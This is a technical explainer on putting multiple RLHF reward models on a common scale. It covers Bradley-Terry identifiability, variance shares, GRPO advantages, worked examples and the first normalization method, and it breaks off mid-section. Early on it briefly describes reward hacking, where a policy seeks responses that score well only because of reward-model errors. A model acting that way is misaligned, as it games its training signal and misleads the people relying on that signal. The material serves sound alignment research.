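# Putting reward models on a common scale before adding them in RLHF

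## Why scores from two reward models cannot simply be added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. A training algorithm then changes the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

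One score often has to cover several qualities at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limits of the standard reward model, since a response can be safe and also unhelpful. Many developers therefore use several reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and add the scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

Here $R$ is the combined reward and $w_k$ is the nominal weight of reward model $k$. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes this weighted sum as the dominant workaround for conflicting objectives and lists sensitivity to scale as one of its faults. The rewards in the sum can be very different in kind. For example, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys Kimi k1.5, which combines automatic correctness checks, a learned reward model, and a length-based reward that has its own explicit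 weight.

Training then maximizes the combined reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty limits reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

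A widely used algorithm for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, computes the combined reward $R_i$ of each, and standardizes within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage. The next update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The scores are added before the total is standardized, so if one reward model's scores vary ten times as much as another's, dividing the total $R_i$ by its standard deviation does not change that ratio.

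So the sum needs a common unit before it starts, and the way developers build reward models does not supply one.

### What the comparisons determine

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It takes the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

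Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from it by maximum likelihood. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The pairwise training loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and it approaches zero as the lead grows.

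Only the difference of two scores for the same prompt enters the loss. Add any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to every score and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to a reward model's scores gives another model that fits the preference data equally well, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. A score of $-9$ on one prompt and $+4$ on another may therefore tell us nothing about which answer is better. This mattered for their work because they took medians across several reward models, and a median is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They added a small penalty on $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the average of the chosen and rejected scores toward zero.

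People often summarize all this by saying that the Bradley-Terry model determines scores "up to shift and scale". The part about shift is right. The part about scale is wrong for the scores themselves, and the error matters here. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer one response. The matching score gap is 1.10. Double every score and the gap becomes 2.20, which predicts 90% agreement, and the loss goes up. With the logistic function fixed, then, the data do settle the size of score differences within a prompt. A proof in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) makes the same point in general form: one reward function reproduces the preference probabilities of another only if the two differ by a constant. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the gap converges on

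$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who choose $y_1$. One unit of score is one unit of log-odds, and it multiplies the odds of the choice by about 2.72.

What the comparisons leave open is the scale of the *quality* behind the choices. Let $q(x,y)$ be that quality, and let annotators perceive it with noise of size $b$. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)}{b}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{b} + C(x).$$

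Doubling both the quality gap and the noise in annotators' judgments leaves their choice probabilities unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators with random biases and note that the utilities can absorb the noise constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) writes the constant explicitly as an inverse temperature multiplying the quality difference, while most reward-model papers set it to one.

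Now take two reward models and one quality gap of the same size in each. Annotators who judge harmlessness agree on it 90% of the time. Annotators who judge helpfulness find their task murkier and agree 65% of the time. The fitted score gaps are

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62.$$

With nominal weights of 1 and 1, harmlessness counts about three and a half times as much as helpfulness for the same difference in quality. This imbalance comes entirely from the units of the raw scores, because the marginal weights (the change in $R$ when one raw score rises by a unit) are both exactly 1.

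*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this noise as a result of annotators' limited attention. In the model, an annotator's choice depends on the true difference in reward multiplied by attention. If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the reward, as $1/b$ does above. But when attention varies, a 50–50 split can arise either because the responses are close in value or because the difference is large but hard to spot, as with a fluent answer that is subtly misleading. Xing proves that one cannot in general distinguish these cases from choice probabilities alone, however many labels one collects.

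The problem is worse when annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others. Xing gives an example with three responses of true value 2, 1 and 0. Every pairwise majority favors the better response, but annotators attend much more closely when comparing the lower two, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the middle response above the best one. Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot correct this. There is also some evidence of the problem in human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two language models. The votes contain cycles larger than sampling noise, which no single score per response can reproduce. Using a single noise constant $b$ for each reward model is therefore a useful simplification.

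### Other causes of unequal scales

All of the above assumes that the fit has converged and that the log-odds are finite. Often neither holds.

If the chosen response wins almost every time, $p$ approaches 1 and the score gap has no finite value to converge on. A 99% agreement rate corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, so a small amount of label noise can determine the scale. Preference data can come very close to this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) built 245,898 pairs by taking the best and worst responses from a pool of models with very unequal capability. On a judge's scale from 1 to 5, the mean margin was 3.77 out of a possible 4, and 97.9% of pairs were at least two points apart. If a Bradley-Terry model were fitted to pairs like these, little except the end of training would stop its scores from spreading.

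The length of training matters for the same reason. The loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a force proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the current gap. At a gap of 4, $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is only 0.018, but it never reaches zero, so further training keeps widening the gap. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined the source of this growth. A reward model is usually a language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the last hidden state (the network's internal vector for the text) into a score. In the paper's runs, with a Qwen2.5 and a Llama-3.2 model of three billion parameters each, the size of the linear layer stayed near 1, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses kept increasing in both mean and variance. Two developers who use the same data but stop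 training at different points can therefore end up with scores in different units.

Regularization can have the opposite effect, but two penalties that both aim to center the scores may affect scale differently. Hong and colleagues penalize the squared average score of each batch, which narrowed the spread of hidden-state sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty acts on the sum of a pair's scores, so it mainly fixes their offset and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

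Some developers change the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ inside the logistic function, so the loss became $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m)$, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 against one rated 2 gets $m = 3$. A score gap of 3 then incurs the same loss as a tie would without the margin, and the scores spread further apart than they would if they matched the log-odds alone. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

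Many rewards are not Bradley-Terry scores at all. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) pairs a Bradley-Terry head with a multi-objective head trained with squared error on ratings, so one system outputs both log-odds and rating points. Outcome reward models predict the probability that an answer is correct, a number between 0 and 1. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, yields an implicit reward from log-probabilities. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that DPO-trained models return large negative numbers because the score adds up log-probabilities over the whole response. It also found that the scores of ordinary reward models usually do not follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which one might want for reinforcement learning.

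*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest numbers on how much real reward models' scores differ. In the study, ten leading open reward models each scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the ten appear below, with standard deviations calculated as the square roots of the published variances.

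| Reward model | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.42 | 11.99 | 3.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.27 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.61 | 9.56 | 3.09 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.04 |

The first two rows are versions of one model, with the same developer, base and size, yet their spreads differ by a factor of 3.4. Between the top and bottom rows, the factor is nearly a hundred or more. These figures are not suitable for setting weights directly, because they come from a single prompt and most of the "answers" are word fragments or bits of code that no policy would produce. The relevant spread in training is the one over the policy's own responses, and a reward model's share of the combined variance also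 depends on correlations between the models' scores. All ten distributions also have a long tail of high scores, longer in some models than in others, so two reward models with equal standard deviations would still not be on identical scales.

### What the weights do to the trained policy

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows which of these differences matter. Fix a prompt and define

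$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into the objective and the reference policy drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[R - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

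The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the same solution for an arbitrary reward. With a weighted sum in place of $R$ it reads

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\right),$$

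and for two responses to the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta}\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

A shift $C(x)$ in any reward model cancels in the last bracket. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this as a lemma, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses it in a multi-objective method. The arbitrary offsets therefore don't change the optimal policy when the rewards are simply added, but they do matter when someone takes a minimum across reward models or applies a nonlinear transform.

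A change of scale does not cancel. Multiplying $r_k$ by $a$ has the same effect as multiplying $w_k$ by $a$. Replacing a reward model with a version whose scores have 3.4 times the spread therefore amounts to multiplying its weight by roughly 3.4, even if the weight in the configuration file stays the same. The weights and $\beta$ matter only through the ratios $w_k/\beta$, so doubling every weight is the same as halving $\beta$.

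In the earlier example, suppose $y_1$ is more helpful than $y_2$ by the same underlying amount that $y_2$ is more harmless than $y_1$, and the reference policy produces both equally often. With both weights and $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy produces $y_2$ $e^{2.20-0.62}$, or about 4.8, times as often as $y_1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces $y_2$ about seven million times as often. A developer who meant the two qualities to count equally would need a weight of about 3.5 on helpfulness to make the responses equally likely.

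In practice, training stops before reaching this optimum. GRPO also departs from the formula because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward separately for each prompt. In both cases, rescaling a score is still equivalent to rescaling its weight, because the equivalence already holds in the reward $R$ itself.

### Whether the raw unit is worth keeping

There is a reasonable case for not normalizing Bradley-Terry scores. If both reward models are accurate, their scores are both in log-odds, which is a kind of common unit. When each $w_k$ equals $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the annotators' odds on each criterion. Criteria on which annotators are decisive therefore move the policy much more than those on which they are nearly indifferent. Rescaling the scores to the same spread removes this difference and may turn a faint preference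 into a strong one.

The opposing view is that the raw unit mostly reflects noise and training choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the scores of standard reward models as relative and uncalibrated. Sun and colleagues observe that picking the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly, so any increasing transform of the true reward is enough. A developer who tests a reward model by its ranking accuracy therefore has no particular reason to keep noise and training choices out of the unit, even though they affect a sum of scores.

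Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that a single choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. When they added signals of strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, their method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on synthetic data with 61% to 83% of the labels. So preferences do differ in strength, and standard training recovers those differences only in part. But the method compares these signals only within homogeneous sets, such as one annotator's answers, because differences between people and tasks distort them. Adding a harmlessness score to a helpfulness score means comparing strength across tasks, and often across annotators, instructions and prompts as well.

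Reading score gaps as log-odds seems worth defending only where someone has checked it against held-out pairs that several people have judged. Among pairs with a predicted gap near 2.2, about 90% of the judgments should favor the higher-scoring response. If a reward model fails this check, its unit reflects its training run, and little is lost by replacing that unit. The unit of a model that passes does measure agreement among judges, but that agreement depends on both how much a difference matters and how easy it is to see. The check doesn't apply to a length bonus or a rating from 1 to 5, because those numbers were never log-odds.

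## Measure how much influence each reward model already has

The first step is to measure how much each reward model's raw scores already influence the total, which requires no training. A developer samples several responses per prompt from the starting policy and scores every response with every reward model. For each prompt, they then compute the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores and the correlation between each pair of models' scores.

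Responses borrowed from a benchmark won't do, because the spread of a reward model's scores depends on who wrote the responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the variance of a reward for one policy and one prompt, and rewrite it in terms of pairs of responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

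The variance is large when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses that this policy is likely to produce. They prove that the same reward model can give high variance for one policy and low variance for another. They also prove that low variance slows learning. In their analysis, the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The theorem concerns a single reward, but the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A reward model that gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores therefore contributes little to the total gradient, however accurate it is.

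The statistics also have to be computed within each prompt. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and pooling prompts would mix those offsets into the spread. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 within prompts, while the prompt means vary with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5^2+3^2} = 3.04$, about six times the within-prompt spread that determines which response gains probability.

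A few hundred prompts with eight or more responses each should be enough. With eight responses to a single prompt, the correlation between two unrelated sets of scores has a standard error of 0.38. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces that to about 0.02.

### Nominal weight, marginal weight and variance share

In a plain weighted sum of raw scores, the marginal weight (the change in the combined reward $R$ per unit of raw score) equals the nominal weight $w_k$ for every prompt and at every score. Transforming the scores before adding them can make the two weights differ. For example, dividing a score by a standard deviation of 2 halves its marginal weight. Marginal weights give the exchange rate between raw scores, so if both are 1, gaining one point of helpfulness makes up for losing one point of harmlessness.

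An exchange rate does not tell us how much the responses actually differ on each quality. For that we need the variance share, which follows from the variance of a sum. Covariance is linear, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k,\; R\Big) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R).$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ gives one share per reward model, and the shares add up to 1:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_k w_j\,\rho_{jk}\,\sigma_j\sigma_k}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

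Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of model $k$'s scores and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the scores of models $j$ and $k$. The first term in the numerator is the model's own variance, and the second comes from its covariance with the other models. Each pair of models adds $2w_jw_k\mathrm{Cov}(r_j,r_k)$ to the total variance, and by convention the formula assigns half of that to each model.

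Scale enters the first term squared. If a new version of a reward model has 3.4 times the spread of the old one, as with the two Skywork versions above, its own variance is nearly 12 times as large. With only two reward models, the covariance terms are identical and cancel when we subtract one share from the other:

$$s_1 - s_2 = \frac{w_1^2\sigma_1^2 - w_2^2\sigma_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

Two models therefore have equal shares exactly when $w_1\sigma_1 = w_2\sigma_2$, whatever the correlation between them. With three or more models, correlations matter too.

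*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the same expansion to the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Its example has four responses and three rewards. The first two rewards nearly agree (correlation 0.98), and the third has a much larger scale. The third reward's own variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or 91.1%. Adding its half of the covariances raises its share of the variance to 93.3%, which leaves 3.3% for each of the other two.

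How to average the shares over prompts depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives every group of responses the same total variance, so the plain average of the per-prompt shares is the right summary. Without that division, prompts with widely spread scores count for more, so it is better to average the variances and covariances over prompts first and compute the shares from those averages.

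### A worked example

This example uses one prompt and four responses, A to D, each with a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Both nominal weights are 1. The standard deviations are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the number of responses, before taking the square root.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −0.6 | 5.4 | 1.14 |
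| B | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.57 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | −0.19 |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.53 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.236 | 0.447 | 2.098 | 1 |

The sums rank the responses A, B, C, D, the same order as helpfulness alone. Neighboring responses differ by 2 points of helpfulness, while the most and least harmless responses differ by only 1.2 points of harmlessness, so reassigning these harmlessness scores among the responses could not change the order. The update will raise the probability of A, the least harmless response, and slightly lower that of C, the most harmless.

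The correlation between the two scores is −0.4, and so is the covariance, because the standard deviations happen to multiply to 1. The variance of the sum is $5 + 0.2 - 2(0.4) = 4.4$, and the shares are

$$s_{\text{help}} = \frac{5-0.4}{4.4} = 1.045, \qquad s_{\text{harm}} = \frac{0.2-0.4}{4.4} = -0.045.$$

A reward model's share is negative when its weighted scores correlate negatively with the rest of the sum and vary too little to outweigh that correlation. For two models the condition is $w_k\sigma_k < -\rho\,w_j\sigma_j$, which holds here because $0.447 < 0.4 \times 2.236 = 0.894$. Across these four responses, a higher total tends to go with lower harmlessness (correlation −0.21). Helpfulness has a share above 1 because adding the harmlessness scores slightly reduces the variance of the sum, which would be 5 without them.

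Training still rewards harmlessness itself. Its marginal weight is 1, so between two equally helpful responses, the more harmless one would win by the full difference in their harmlessness scores, but this prompt has no such pair. With the weight on helpfulness at 1, the weight on harmlessness would have to exceed 2 for harmlessness to have a positive share, and reach 5 for the two shares to be equal.

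### The same weights with different policies and prompts

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's pass rate, so automatic checks show clearly how variance depends on the policy. For code generation, Hu and colleagues combine seven rewards, including 0.60 for passing all tests and 0.25 for running without an error. They also publish each untrained model's success rates on a test set of LeetCode problems, which is enough to calculate the weighted variances.

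| Starting policy | Runs without error | Passes all tests | Variance from running (weight 0.25) | Variance from passing (weight 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion parameters | 61.4% | 1.75% | 0.0148 | 0.0062 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 80.7% | 14.9% | 0.0097 | 0.0457 |

For the small model, the reward for merely running has more than twice the variance of the reward for being correct, although its nominal weight is less than half as large. For the larger model, with the same formula, the reward for being correct has almost five times the variance of the reward for running. These figures pool all problems and leave out the covariances, so they are only a rough guide to each reward's share within a prompt. They still show why a developer who moves a set of weights to a new policy should measure again.

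The extreme case is a reward that doesn't vary at all within a group. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines an accuracy reward of weight $\delta$ with a diversity reward of weight $1-\delta$, and considers groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. Accuracy then has zero variance, and only the diversity term is left. GRPO's division has a striking effect here, since the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

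$$A_i = \frac{(1-\delta)\big(d_i - \bar d\big)}{(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{std}(d)} = \frac{d_i-\bar d}{\mathrm{std}(d)},$$

where $d_i$ is the diversity score of response $i$ and $\bar d$ is the group's mean. The diversity reward determines the whole advantage, whether its nominal weight is 0.5 or 0.01. That may be welcome, since the group would otherwise provide no training signal. It can also let a minor bonus, for length or format, steer the policy on every prompt that is too easy or too hard. Besides the average shares, then, it is worth counting the prompts on which each reward is constant.

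### Exams and country rankings

Educational testers faced the same problem decades earlier. Suppose an exam has an essay and a multiple-choice part that each count for half. Essay marks have a standard deviation of 3, multiple-choice marks have a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.5. The essay then accounts for 11% of the variance in the total mark, so the multiple-choice part largely determines who comes top. According to *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), Stanley and Wang (1968) and Wang and Stanley (1970) called this share, $w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,R)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, the "effective weight".

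Paruolo and colleagues study composite indicators, the weighted averages behind rankings of countries and universities. They imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a third of the weight on each. If publications have a variance of 7, the others have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total score and the other two for 1/9 each. If the dean standardizes all three scores, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the share for publications is 0.23, against 0.39 for each of the others. With three or more scores, equal variances don't guarantee equal influence.

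The paper nevertheless argues against the variance share because it can be negative and so cannot be read as a piece of the variance. It recommends the correlation ratio, the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall on average if one component were held fixed. This ratio is never negative and captures nonlinear relations. For linear relations, it equals the squared correlation between the component and the total. In the dean's second case, teaching has 1.7 times the influence of publications by variance share but 2.9 times by squared correlation.

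For reward models, the sign seems too useful to give up. In the four-response example, harmlessness has a variance share of −0.045, which means it tends to fall as the sum rises. Its squared correlation with the sum is 0.045, which looks like a small contribution in the right direction. Reporting the plain correlation next to the share is a reasonable compromise. *MO-GRPO* (2025) states its theoretical results in terms of the correlation between each reward and the advantage.

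In real indices, a component's influence can differ greatly from its stated weight. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) measured influence with the correlation ratio, rescaled so that the components' values add up to 1. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries run their oil, gas and mining sectors, gives a weight of 0.4 to reporting practices and 0.2 to each of three other components. Reporting practices had a measured influence of 0.303, barely more than the 0.276 of a component with half its weight. All four components correlate positively, some of them strongly, so raising one component's weight usually raises the influence of the components it correlates with too. Matching the intended balance exactly required giving one component a negative weight.

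The Good Country Index is the more instructive case for RLHF. It averages each country's rank on seven components, weighting each at 1/7, or 0.143. Becker and colleagues found that the components' influence ranged from 0.235 for culture to 0.017 for international peace and security, which correlates negatively with the other six. Unequal scales can't explain these differences, because ranks of the same 125 countries all have about the same spread.

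Their advice on negative correlations applies less well to reward models. They regard such correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem and mention an index for which the conclusion was to publish the components side by side, without a total. But developers combine helpfulness and harmlessness because the two conflict on some prompts, and an algorithm that trains on a weighted sum needs a total for each response.

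### Evidence from a speech model

A variance share describes the scores before training, but an experiment on synthetic speech suggests that it also predicts what training does, at least in direction. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-speech models that imitate a speaker from a short recording. They used three rewards: similarity to the speaker's voice, how accurately a speech recognizer could transcribe the result, and a predicted rating of audio quality called DNSMOS. Voice similarity had a smaller standard deviation than audio quality. Their standard method divides each reward by its standard deviation over the batch before adding them.

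When they left out that division, audio quality improved much faster and voice similarity more slowly than in a run that assigned each prompt to a single reward at random. That run is a sensible baseline because no group mixes rewards with different scales, but it also differs from the unnormalized run in more than scale. The evidence is learning curves for one model, CosyVoice 3.0, on 200 validation utterances. It supports the claim that the higher-variance reward gains influence, but doesn't show how closely the gain follows the variance share.

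Wang and colleagues also varied the weight on audio quality with normalization switched on. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 1.0 made quality improve faster and voice similarity improve more slowly. At 0.2, quality stayed near its starting level. They settled on 0.4, with 1.0 for each of the other two rewards, so they evidently did not want equal influence. Normalization let them anticipate the effect of each weight, but they still had to choose the balance.

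### When no normalization is needed

Sometimes the reward models' measured shares of influence are already close to the intended balance. Rescaling then has little benefit and adds error from estimating the standard deviations.

Normalization is also less pressing when someone has fitted the weights to the raw scores, since a weight of 5 can make up for a scale that is five times too small. Partly for this reason, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns the weights from pairwise preferences, in simulated grid worlds. It still normalizes the rewards, because with very large scores a single comparison could rule out much of the range of possible weights.

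The clearest case is a single model with several outputs, or heads, trained on one rating scale. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses, annotators grade helpfulness and correctness from 0 to 4, with a written description of each grade. A developer may reasonably decide that one grade of helpfulness is worth one grade of correctness, and the marginal weights then express that decision directly. If the policy's responses hardly differ in correctness, correctness will appropriately have a small variance share.

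This depends on the heads being calibrated, meaning that responses with a predicted grade of 3 should have an average human grade of 3. The check should use the policy's own responses as well as held-out data from the original set. If the heads are calibrated, each score is an expected grade, and the weighted sum of the scores is the expected weighted sum of the grades. Dividing each score by its standard deviation would distort that total. Suppose human grades have a standard deviation of 1 on both qualities, but one head explains 64% of their variance and the other only 16%. The calibrated predictions then have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4, and standardizing them would double the relative weight of the less accurate head.

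## Standardize each reward model with one mean and one standard deviation

When the measured shares are far from the intended balance, the simplest correction is to give every reward model's scores the same spread. Standardizing, or z-scoring, can do this with one mean and one standard deviation per reward model, which then apply to every prompt. A developer takes three steps:

1. Score a calibration set, meaning a collection of prompts and responses, with every reward model.
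2. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each model's scores over the whole set.
3. In training, subtract $\mu_k$ from each new score and divide by $\sigma_k$ before applying the weights.

The combined reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k(x,y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The marginal weight is now $w_k/\sigma_k$ on every prompt, so the nominal weights set how much one standard deviation of each reward counts. With both at 1, a gain of one standard deviation in helpfulness offsets a loss of one standard deviation in harmlessness.

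Only the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ matters here, because subtracting a constant mean changes neither the optimal policy nor GRPO's advantages. If the calibration set pools many prompts, $\sigma_k$ also includes variation from the arbitrary offsets between prompts, which a per-prompt baseline would remove. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ then balances the reward models only approximately within a prompt.

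Here are the four responses from the earlier example again, serving as their own calibration set, with both nominal weights still at 1.

| Response | Helpfulness, standardized | Harmlessness, standardized | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.342 | −1.342 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.894 | 0.82 |
| C | −0.447 | 1.342 | 0.894 | 0.82 |
| D | −1.342 | −0.447 | −1.789 | −1.63 |

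The marginal weights are now 0.447 for helpfulness and 2.236 for harmlessness, the 1:5 ratio required for equal shares. The correlation is still −0.4, so the variance of the sum is $1+1-0.8=1.2$ and each share is $(1-0.4)/1.2 = 0.5$. Response A, the most helpful and least harmless, had the largest advantage before, but its advantage is now 0. C's advantage rises from −0.19 to 0.82 and ties with B's, because B's 2-point lead in helpfulness adds as much to the sum as C's 0.4-point lead in harmlessness.

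Some developers avoid scaling rewards separately because it can reorder responses like this. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), on training planners for mobile devices, objects to dividing each reward by its spread within a group for this reason, and keeps the original sum instead. The objection is strong when someone chose the weights with the raw units in mind, but much weaker for two learned reward models whose units result from training.

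An experiment in *SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how weighting standardized scores affects results outside RLHF. *SCORE* generates audio from text descriptions and uses two reward models to select among candidates, without training the generator. One reward model (CLAP) measures how well the sound matches the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rates production quality from 0 to 10, with most ratings between 5 and 7. Dividing the ratings by 10 gives both scores the same nominal range but leaves them with very different means and spreads, so *SCORE* standardizes both with statistics from the training set. The table shows the results of its search method for three weightings.

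| Weight on text match / quality | Text match | Production quality |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.65 | 5.73 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.72 | 6.34 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.74 | 6.09 |

Each change of weight moved both measures in the expected direction, and every setting did better on both than no selection. This shows that the weights work as controls after standardizing. The experiment didn't include a weighted sum of raw scores, so it doesn't show how well the weights would have worked without standardizing.

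### Which responses supply the statistics

OpenAI's early systems differed in whether they rescaled rewards or only shifted them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting language model. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts in 2020, only shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. InstructGPT, in 2022, also used only a shift, chosen so that its labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

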